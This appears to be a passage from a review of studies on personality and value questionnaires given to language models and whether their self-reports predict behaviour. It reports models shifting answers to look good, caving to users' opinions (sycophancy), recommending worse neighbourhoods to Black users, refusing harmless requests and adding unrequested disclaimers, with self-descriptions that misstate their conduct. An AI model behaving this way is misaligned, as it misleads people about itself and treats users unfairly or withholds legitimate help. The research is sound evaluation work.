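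On the BFI-44, η² fell from 0.492 to 0.241, and it fell in all eight models. On the PVQ-40, it fell only from 0.526 to 0.432, and three models showed no drop. Agreement with the reply probabilities rose from 0.31 to 0.42 on the BFI-44 and from 0.26 to 0.46 on the PVQ-40. This rise is the strongest support for the researchers' explanation, because rewriting that only made the items worse would be unlikely to bring them closer to a different measure.

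Comparisons between four base models and their instruction-tuned versions support the same conclusion for values. Tuning raised η² from 0.417 to 0.613 on the original PVQ-40 but left it almost unchanged on the rewritten version (0.453 before tuning and 0.447 after). The BFI-44 results showed no consistent pattern.

Personas also affected the two measures differently. The researchers told seven models to answer as, for example, a left-wing person or someone over 80, and compared the resulting shifts in values with real differences between groups in a European survey. On an index where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match, the average was 0.60 for the PVQ-40 and −0.03 for the reply probabilities. A researcher who checked these personas only with the questionnaire would greatly overestimate how well they carry over to other text.

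### Other explanations for the missing structure

The reply probabilities may be a poor measure of the traits. Song and colleagues summed the log-probabilities of the tokens (the pieces of text that a model predicts) in each reply, which penalises long replies. For example, a 60-token reply averaging −2.0 per token totals −120, while a 90-token reply averaging −1.9 totals −171, although the second is more probable per token. When they averaged per token instead, the agreement with the PVQ-40 fell from 0.31 to −0.04. The trait structure was still missing, so length alone does not explain its absence.

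Some queries also make every reply easier to predict, and different traits appear in replies to different queries. The main analysis did not subtract each query's average, so these differences could hide a model's preference for, for example, the more agreeable of two replies to the same query. Neuroticism, the trait that stands out most from the others on the questionnaire, was scored from only five queries, against 53 for agreeableness.

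Even people's ratings showed little structure in these replies. In ratings from people whose answers had not been used to label the replies, η² was 0.084 for values, against 0.023 expected by chance. For the Big Five, it was 0.032 against 0.018, and the difference was not significant. The lack of Big Five structure in models is therefore weak evidence that they lack the traits. The result for values is more informative, although an η² near 0.5 was never likely.

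The prepared replies were also unlike what some of the models would have written. The researchers had each model write ten replies to each query, then ranked these and the five prepared replies by probability. For both Gemma models, the best prepared reply had a median rank of 11, below all ten of the model's own. For four of the other models, its median rank was 1.

A model may answer the rewritten items less consistently because they describe specific acts that don't apply to it, such as repairing a leaking pipe. The researchers checked the new wording with language models and text encoders, but without people's answers it is hard to know whether the items still measure the same traits equally well.

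The study gives good reason not to treat consistent questionnaire answers as proof of a disposition, but it is much weaker evidence that the models have no dispositions.

### Telling a model to make a good impression

Before these studies, in 2024, Salecha and colleagues reported that models' Big Five scores skewed towards the socially desirable end of each scale. They also found that GPT-4's scores skewed further as the number of questions in a batch rose from 1 to 20. A model can recognise a personality test more easily when it is given more questions at once.

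Okada and colleagues measured how far such answers can move. Their nine models, from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families, completed the questionnaire twice as each of the 50 personas, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to give a really good impression. For each trait, the effect of the second instruction was

effect size = mean shift towards the desirable end / standard deviation of the shifts

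With ordinary ratings, scores on all five traits moved in the desirable direction in all nine models. The average effect size was above 0.5 for most models, and Okada and colleagues advise researchers to avoid effects that large.

Studies should report the raw shift alongside this effect size. If every persona's score rose by about 0.10 and the standard deviation of those shifts was 0.05, the effect size would be 2.0 even though the change was trivial. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores instead would give a much smaller number, so comparisons with studies of human faking need to use the same denominator.

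Okada and colleagues then tried a forced-choice format, in which the respondent compares two statements instead of rating each one. Li, Shi and colleagues had already given forced-choice tests to six models in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*. Okada and colleagues added pairs matched for desirability, such as "Accept people as they are" and "Enjoy hearing new ideas", so that neither statement was obviously more flattering. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the statements' desirability. On a sample of 100 adjectives, each model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's. The final test had 30 pairs, and the two statements in a pair differed by an average of 0.03 on a nine-point desirability scale.

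The pairs reduced the effect of the good-impression instruction in every model, typically to below 0.5 and often to nearly zero for individual traits. Recovery is the correlation between the estimated scores and the personas' intended profiles under honest instructions. It was often higher with ratings, but with the pairs it was still 0.50 or above for most models. The pairs were at a slight disadvantage, because the same 60 statements give 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons.

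### Scoring forced choices

The simplest way to score a forced-choice test is to count how often the respondent picks each trait's statements. With 30 pairs, every respondent's counts add up to 30, so no respondent can score high or low on every trait. Psychologists call such scores ipsative. They show which of a respondent's traits are stronger than others, but they don't support comparisons between respondents.

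Suppose model A is two standard deviations above average in caution and one above average in politeness. Model B is one below average in caution and two below average in politeness. Both pick the cautious statement over the polite one and get the same caution count, although A is three standard deviations more cautious.

The fixed total also forces negative correlations between traits. If k trait counts have equal variances and an average correlation r, the variance of their total is proportional to k + k(k − 1)r. The total never varies, so its variance is zero and r = −1 / (k − 1). With five traits, the average correlation is −0.25, regardless of how the traits are actually related.

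Thurstonian item response theory avoids the fixed total by modelling how attractive each statement is to the respondent. Okada and colleagues give each statement an attractiveness μ = aθ, where θ is the respondent's level of the statement's trait and *a* is the statement's discrimination, again negative for reverse keying. The choice depends on the difference:

signal = (μ of the right statement − μ of the left statement) / √2

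A larger signal makes stronger preferences for the right statement more likely, through thresholds like those in the graded response model. Suppose the right statement is about caution and the left about politeness, and the threshold for preferring the right one is zero. The probability of choosing caution depends on the discriminations as follows:

| Discriminations (caution, politeness) | Respondent at +1 on both traits | Respondent at −1 on both traits |
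|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 1.0 and −1.0 | 80% | 20% |

The choice in the first row gives no information about a respondent's overall level. The second row gives a little because one statement reflects its trait more strongly. The third gives the most, but it pairs a polite or cautious statement with a rude one, so a respondent who wants to look good can easily tell which to choose.

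The keying of the matched pairs limits what they can show. In 18 of the 30 pairs, both statements have the same keying. The other 12 pair a neuroticism statement with an oppositely keyed statement from another trait, and low neuroticism is the desirable end. In every pair, then, both statements indicate the desirable end of their traits or both indicate the undesirable end. If the statements had equal discriminations, a model that moved by the same amount towards the desirable end of all five traits would give exactly the same answers as before.

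The format itself therefore causes some of the reduction in the effect size. This helps prevent inflated scores, but it would also hide a real difference between a model with five desirable traits and one with none. The recovery correlations do not show whether the test can detect such differences. Okada and colleagues gave the personas' traits the correlations found in people, which average about 0.31 once neuroticism is reversed. With such profiles, a test that measured each persona's relative strengths perfectly but did not measure its overall level would still reach a recovery correlation of about 0.74.

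Matched pairs are better suited to claims such as "this model is more cautious than it is sociable" than to claims that one model has more desirable traits than another.

### Checks to run on a trait score

Four checks are practical for most questionnaires. Each addresses a different way in which recognition could affect the score.

| Check | What it can show | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
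| Fresh items, written for the study and kept private | Whether the score depends on having seen the published items | That the model recognises the trait in the new items |
| Paraphrases | Whether the score depends on exact wording | Memory of the content, or recognition of the trait |
| Scenarios that do not name the trait | Whether the pattern appears without obvious cues | That the scenarios measure something else |
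| Honest and good-impression instructions | How far the score can move when the model tries to look good | That the "honest" answers were already flattering |

For the first check, the fresh items should be as easy to agree with as the published ones. A researcher can test this on people. Suppose people average 3.5 on both sets, while a model averages 4.6 on the published items and 4.1 on the fresh ones. A difference of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.15 is strong evidence that something about the published items raises the model's score. If there is no difference, exact recall probably matters little, but a fresh item such as "I forgive people easily" still makes the trait obvious.

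Paraphrases should include some that describe behaviour without naming the trait, as the rewritten items in Song and colleagues' study did. The researcher can ask the model, in a separate conversation, which trait each version measures. If scores fall as the model recognises the trait less often, wording that reveals the trait probably contributes to the score. But the harder the trait is to recognise, the greater the risk that the item no longer measures it.

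A low correlation between the questionnaire and the scenarios could come from a flaw in either measure, so researchers should first check whether different scenarios for the same trait agree with each other, comparing replies to the same query where possible. Agreement between the questionnaire and the scenarios is more informative than disagreement, although a model may recognise a staged dilemma as a test too.

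The instruction contrast is the easiest check to misread. A large shift between the honest and good-impression scores shows that the questionnaire is easy to fake, but not that the model fakes it under ordinary instructions. A small shift may mean that the model does not follow the instruction to make a good impression, or that its honest score was already near the top of the scale. Adding an instruction to make a bad impression helps to separate these cases. If the model scores 1.5 out of 5 when told to make a bad impression, 4.8 when told to answer honestly and 4.9 when told to make a good impression, then instructions can change its answers, and its honest answers are already almost as flattering as possible.

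Even with that result, the honest score may be accurate, because developers train assistants to be patient and considerate, and a model that rates itself as highly agreeable may be right. In that case, subtracting a general desirability factor from the scores would remove part of the trait along with the flattery. The researcher would have to watch the model deal with rude or unreasonable users to find out whether it is as forgiving as its answers suggest.

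## Testing whether scores predict behaviour

The most direct test of a trait score is whether respondents with higher scores act differently. This requires a measure from outside the questionnaire, which psychologists call a criterion. For a caution score, the criterion might be how often a model asks the user before deleting files. A good criterion shows whether the score reflects more than how respondents answer questionnaires, but a poor one can hide a real relation or create a false one.

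### Setting up the test

1. Choose a behaviour that the trait should affect, and state the expected direction before collecting data.
2. Measure the behaviour in separate conversations, so that the model's questionnaire answers cannot influence its actions.
3. Estimate the reliability of the criterion across the same respondents.
4. Correlate the scores with the criterion, using one row per respondent.
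5. Report a confidence interval, and check how much the result changes without each developer's models.

Suppose 25 models each complete 40 tasks that involve deleting files, and the researcher records how often each model asks first. To estimate the reliability of this criterion, the researcher splits the tasks at random into two sets of 20 and correlates the models' results on the two sets. If the correlation is 0.45, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 2 × 0.45 / 1.45 = 0.62 for all 40 tasks. Ideally, the researcher averages this estimate over many random splits.

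Now suppose the caution scores correlate 0.24 with the criterion. The usual interval comes from Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with a standard error of 1 / √(N − 3)

The value of z is 0.245 and its standard error is 0.213. Converting the limits back into correlations gives an interval of −0.17 to 0.58, so the data are consistent with anything from a weak negative relation to a fairly strong positive one.

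### Correcting for unreliability

Rearranging the earlier formula for how measurement error weakens a correlation gives an estimate of what the correlation would be without the error:

corrected r = r / √(r_xx × r_yy)

Here r_xx is the reliability of the questionnaire score and r_yy is that of the criterion. If they are 0.36 and 0.62, the denominator is 0.47 and the corrected correlation is 0.24 / 0.47 = 0.51. The denominator is also the upper limit on the expected uncorrected correlation, which would be only 0.47 even if the trait fully determined the behaviour.

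The correction does not make the data more informative. Dividing the limits of the interval by 0.47 gives −0.36 to 1.23, and the upper limit is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1. When reliabilities are low, the corrected correlation is also sensitive to small errors in estimating them. If the questionnaire's reliability were 0.20 instead of 0.36, the corrected correlation would be 0.68.

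Response bias causes a different problem because correcting for unreliability with alpha does not remove its effect. In the earlier ten-item example with only forward-keyed items, alpha was 0.91 but the trait accounted for 9 per cent of the variance in scores. If the trait correlates 0.50 with a perfectly measured behaviour and the bias is unrelated to that behaviour, the expected correlation between scores and behaviour is 0.50 × √0.09 = 0.15. The correction raises this only to 0.15 / √0.91 = 0.16. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the trait barely predicts the behaviour, because response bias lowered the correlation.

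If the same bias affects both measures, it makes the correlation between them too high rather than too low. For example, a preference for flattering text might raise both a model's questionnaire score and a judge's rating of its replies. The correction would then enlarge a correlation that has nothing to do with the trait.

Someone who wants to predict behaviour from a score should use the uncorrected correlation, because the score will contain measurement error.

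### How well people's answers predict

Kocielnik and colleagues cite research on people in which the correlation between a broad personality trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds about 0.20. Intentions to perform a particular behaviour correlate with it more strongly, at 0.47 on average. If both measures are normally distributed, the higher-scoring of two people shows more of the behaviour 56 per cent of the time at a correlation of 0.20, and 66 per cent of the time at 0.47.

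Human personality tests predict single acts poorly but predict averages of many acts better. A near-zero correlation between a language model's trait score and a single act is therefore weaker evidence against the questionnaire than it may seem. Suppose 20 behaviours each correlate 0.20 with a trait and 0.20 with one another. The trait's correlation with their average is then 0.20 × √20 / √(1 + 19 × 0.20) = 0.41. If the questionnaire works as well for models as it does for people, its scores should correlate above 0.20 with a model's behaviour averaged over many situations.

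It is hard to detect a correlation between trait scores and behaviour of the size found in humans when a study tests only a few models. A researcher needs about 194 independent models to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.20 at the usual 0.05 significance level.

### Self-reports against rated conversations

When a Big Five score fails to predict what models do, the reason may be that human traits describe models badly. Contreras tried to remove this explanation by writing 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Of these, 240 were statements to rate and 60 were scenarios with four possible responses. The 25 models answered each item 30 times, and a factor analysis of the rated statements produced five factors with alphas of at least 0.93:

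- responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with them
- deference: staying within the request and withholding judgement
- guardedness: caution and refusal
- boldness: original and confident answers
- verbosity: unrequested preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help

For the criterion, Contreras wrote 20 everyday prompts and collected five replies to each from every model, 2,500 in all. Three of the 25 models also judged the replies, but none judged replies from its own developer's models. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies, with a median of 37 ratings per model. The people and the judge models used the same five statements, one per factor.

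| Factor | Self-report with human ratings (95% interval) | Self-report with model judges | Human ratings with model judges | Reliability of human ratings | Self-report with human ratings, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 (−0.21 to 0.46) | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 (−0.54 to 0.23) | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 (−0.49 to 0.16) | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
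| Boldness | 0.10 (−0.33 to 0.47) | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 (−0.18 to 0.70) | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| **Mean** | **0.09 (−0.07 to 0.18)** | **0.13** | **0.51** | | |

The mean correlation between self-report and human ratings was 0.09, and the upper limit of its interval is below the human figure of 0.20 for single behaviours. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. People and model judges agreed at 0.51 on average, so the ratings were not just noise.

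The results for single factors are less certain. Contreras concludes that four of the five corrected correlations stay near zero, but only the point estimates are near zero. Dividing the limits of the intervals by the ceilings gives −0.63 to 0.21 for guardedness, which rules out a strong positive relation, and −0.47 to 0.67 for boldness, which allows anything from a moderate negative relation to a strong positive one.

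The correction also assumes that the questionnaire is almost perfectly reliable. Contreras estimated reliability from the correlation between the two halves of the runs (at least 0.965), which leaves out any error from the choice of items, wording or format. That error may be large, because the scenario items and the rated statements ranked the models in unrelated orders (mean correlation −0.07), even though both were written for the same 12 preliminary traits. If the questionnaire's reliability across wordings and formats were 0.40, for example, the corrected correlation would rise from 0.26 to 0.42 for responsiveness and would reach an impossible 1.14 for verbosity.

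This does not make the questionnaire useful in practice. A buyer could not rely on its scores, because they either do not generalise to other ways of asking or do generalise but have little to do with how the models reply.

Verbosity is the partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, which is 71 per cent of the ceiling. The correlation stayed between 0.20 and 0.47 when Contreras left out each developer's models in turn. Within single prompts, it averaged 0.22 and was positive for 13 of the 20 prompts (p = 0.008). That test treats the prompts as independent, but the same 25 models answered all of them, so a chance match between self-report and style could recur across prompts. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

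Self-reported verbosity also hardly predicted reply length (0.12). It was more closely related to how often models offered further help (0.35), which fits the items, most of which are about unrequested additions rather than length.

Two results show why it matters to check the criterion and the scoring. When Contreras used only the four prompts aimed at responsiveness, self-report correlated −0.42 with human ratings, and the interval excluded zero. But the reliability of those ratings was −0.01, so correcting for unreliability would require the square root of a negative number, and the correlation is probably due to chance. In an earlier version of the analysis, Contreras forgot to reverse the negatively loading items before computing the scores. For guardedness, the faulty scores correlated −0.42 with the correct ones, and fixing the mistake removed a positive correlation between self-reported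 guardedness and the human ratings.

### Model judges as the criterion

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model rate the behaviour instead. This seems a fair substitute for most of Contreras's factors, where human and model ratings correlated at 0.53 to 0.63. The exception is deference, where the correlation was 0.25 and the model judges also agreed poorly with one another.

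For responsiveness, self-report correlated 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but 0.18 with people's ratings of the same models. A researcher who had used only model judges would have reported good evidence for the questionnaire. One possible explanation is that the judges and the models they rate learned similar patterns in training for how a helpful assistant sounds, and that these patterns affect both the self-descriptions and the judgements.

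The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is significant (p = 0.04), but Contreras could have run the same test on any of the five factors and did not correct for this. The judges also rated all 2,500 replies, while people rated only 300, so the judges' averages may contain less error. But unreliable human ratings cannot easily explain the whole gap, because the correlation with them is still only 0.26 after correcting for unreliability.

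Contreras used another test that allows for measurement error. If one shared property accounted for all the correlations between scores from self-report, people and judges, the correlation between self-report and people could not be lower than the product of the other two correlations. The observed correlation is 0.18, and the product is about 0.32. The interval for the difference runs from −0.36 to 0.07, which includes zero, so a single shared property remains possible.

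Controlling for the replies' length, formatting and exclamation marks did not weaken the link between self-reports and the judges' ratings. The judges' ratings of verbosity, however, correlated 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings, so the judges measured little more than length.

Using several judges reduces the errors specific to each one, but not a preference they all share. The researcher therefore needs enough human ratings for each trait to compare the averages for whole models.

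Measures that don't use a judge also need to be checked against people's ratings. Contreras measured guardedness by counting phrases typical of refusals, but people tended to rate models that used more of these phrases as less guarded (a correlation of −0.42). The prompts rarely called for an outright refusal, and the count may have picked up polite deflections instead.

### Prejudice in questionnaires and in letters

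Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models three established questionnaires, on sexism, racism and moral values, and compared the scores with the models' behaviour on tasks that users might give a chatbot. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to white and Black people moving to a new city, and gave advice on moral dilemmas.

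Scores on the different questionnaires correlated with one another roughly as they do in people. Sexism correlated 0.47 with racism, respect for authority correlated 0.43 with protective sexism, and concern for fairness correlated −0.37 with hostile sexism. But the scores had only weak positive or negative correlations with the matching behaviour. In several model families, larger models scored lower on the racism test while recommending worse neighbourhoods to Black users than to white users.

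Jung and colleagues suggest that safety training affects how models respond to a statement such as "Women are too easily offended", but not how they respond to a request for a reference letter. Models that reject offensive statements will score low on both sexism and racism, which would explain why the questionnaires agree with each other but don't predict behaviour. If so, agreement between questionnaires can't replace a behavioural test.

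The study included too few models to firmly establish either half of this result. By Fisher's formula, which is approximate for the rank correlations used here, the confidence intervals for all three correlations between questionnaires include zero. The comparison with behaviour excluded one model that could not follow the task instructions, leaving 16. With that many models, a correlation of zero has a confidence interval of about −0.50 to 0.50.

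The letter task's sexism score is also flawed. It averages five ratios, each comparing how often a category of words appears in letters for women and for men. The published list for the "communal" category, which is supposed to capture a feminine stereotype, includes "her" and "him" but not "his". A letter about a woman uses "her" where a letter about a man uses "his", so ordinary grammar raises the score. An estimate of reliability would not reveal this, because models use pronouns consistently.

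The housing task is a better criterion. The researchers used pairs of requests that differed only in the user's race, and had the model recommend neighbourhoods from a fixed list of 20. They compared the income, rent, unemployment and similar features of the recommended neighbourhoods. A difference between races is direct evidence of unequal treatment, however the model answers questionnaire items about race.

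For the moral dilemmas, GPT-4o labelled the advice as favouring a given value or not. Its labels matched human labels on 88 of 100 answers, and most of the mismatches involved ambiguous advice. These errors may bias comparisons between models, since some models give ambiguous advice more often than others.

### Personas that change the answers but not the actions

The studies so far compared different models. One can also ask whether a single model acts differently when its self-description changes. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models a Big Five inventory and a questionnaire on self-control, and then four tasks:

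- In a card game, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones.
- In a word-matching test, it paired social groups with good or bad attributes.
- In a quiz, it stated its confidence in each answer and then stated it again on review. This produced two measures of honesty.
- To test for sycophancy, the researchers had the model answer a moral dilemma, showed it a conflicting opinion from a user, and checked whether it changed its answer.

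About 24 per cent of the associations between a trait and a behaviour were significant, more than chance would produce. But only 52 per cent of those were in the direction that research on people predicts, and guessing would give 50 per cent. Qwen 235B did best, with 82 per cent of its associations in the expected direction. It was the only model whose interval excluded 50 per cent, though with 12 models, one such result could easily arise by chance.

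A trait score can predict behaviour even if the correlation runs in the opposite direction from the one in humans. If agreeable models were reliably less sycophantic, their agreeableness scores would still help predict sycophancy. The larger weakness is that most of the respondents were one model run with different temperatures and system prompts, which may hardly affect its traits. If a trait barely varies, its score cannot predict much.

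The persona experiment avoids this problem because it changed the trait scores greatly. The researchers told models to be agreeable and tested how well each measure predicted whether a model had been given that instruction. With one version of the persona, an increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52, while the same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by only 1.03. A persona with strong self-control also changed the questionnaire answers but had no significant effect on risk-taking in the card game.

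This is good evidence that a persona can change a questionnaire score without changing a behaviour that the score might seem to predict. It is weaker evidence about agreeableness in general, because an agreeable adviser need not change its mind about a moral dilemma. Personas did affect behaviour in Serapio-García and colleagues' writing task, where the behaviour was closer to the persona's description.

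### Asking about intentions

Kocielnik and colleagues, largely the same group, then tested whether a more specific questionnaire would predict behaviour better. They based it on the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people's intentions depend on their attitude to an act, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. Each item names the behaviour. For example, an item might ask whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in this game, rather than whether it is generally cautious. Eleven models answered these items and a Big Five inventory, and carried out versions of the same four tasks.

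When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the specific items correlated 0.40 on average with behaviour on three of the tasks (risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty). This is close to the human figure of 0.47 for intentions. The best Big Five trait for each of these tasks correlated only 0.06 or 0.07 with behaviour. The table gives results for attitude on the honesty task and for intention on the others. The last column shows whether a model behaved similarly with and without the questionnaire in the conversation.

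| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The method of comparison favours the specific items over the Big Five. Each task had two versions of the specific items, each describing a different policy, such as judging independently or deferring when uncertain. For these items, the researchers scored behaviour by how well it matched the policy described. The Big Five inventory mentions no policy, so on most tasks they correlated its scores with the raw behaviour. They acknowledge this difference and regard it as part of what makes specific items useful.

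However, this scoring can produce a high correlation from very little information. Suppose a model gives the same answer to a dilemma in all 27 settings, and always rates the statements about independence 5 and those about deference 2. Its behaviour matches the policy of independence perfectly and the policy of deference not at all, so the match scores are always 1 and 0. The correlation over the 54 observations is 1.00, even though the data contain only one comparison, repeated 27 times.

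To check for this, the researchers subtracted one version's results from the other's in each setting and correlated the differences. For risk-taking, the correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.46, so that relation does not depend on the contrast between versions. For sycophancy, it fell from 0.47 to −0.02. The honesty result has no comparable check because its two policies are not opposites.

### Agreement that depends on one conversation

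Answering a questionnaire can also change the behaviour it is supposed to predict, which psychologists call priming. The models almost never gave in to the other opinion after answering questions about independent judgement, but after questions about deferring, their behaviour ranged from never giving in to always giving in. When the questionnaire was in a separate conversation, several models that had hardly ever given in, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, did so 75 to 100 per cent of the time.

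The prompts did not instruct the models to act consistently with their answers, but a model may follow its earlier answers as if they were instructions. Ordinary users do not begin by asking a chatbot about its independence, so a safety team that tested sycophancy straight after such a questionnaire would see much less of it than users would.

The correlations from separate conversations are more comparable to research on people, who usually state an intention well before they act on it. The simple average of these correlations across the three tasks is 0.19, far below 0.47.

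For honesty, self-report and behaviour still seem to correlate after separation, with an average correlation of 0.53, but hardly any of the models are close to that average. It comes mostly from Claude 4.5 Haiku, Qwen 235B and Llama 3.3 70B, which had correlations of 0.86 to 0.97. Seven of the other eight models were at 0.15 or below. Across all four tasks, only Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive relation between self-report and behaviour.

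The negative correlation for implicit bias also remains. The models paired words in nearly the same stereotyped way whatever the questionnaire asked, while endorsing the policy of avoiding bias. Their match score is therefore low for the policy they endorse, which makes the correlation negative. This explanation is simpler than Kocielnik and colleagues' comparison to people who show more bias when they try to suppress it. When the researchers compared the two versions within each setting, the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.16. The data do not show that stronger intentions lead to more bias, although the models' stated intentions still give a misleading picture of their word associations.

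When 30 personas replaced the varied settings, the models' self-reports became more consistent from one conversation to the next, but the lost correlations with behaviour did not return. The correlation for sycophancy in separate conversations rose only to 0.09, and the one for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

All these correlations are within single models. Across the 11 models, only one of Kocielnik and colleagues' seven comparisons, between intention and risk-taking, had an interval that excluded zero, and it was a modest 0.24. This gives little support to their claim that models with higher average self-reports also differ in their average behaviour, and that the questionnaire can therefore help a buyer choose between models.
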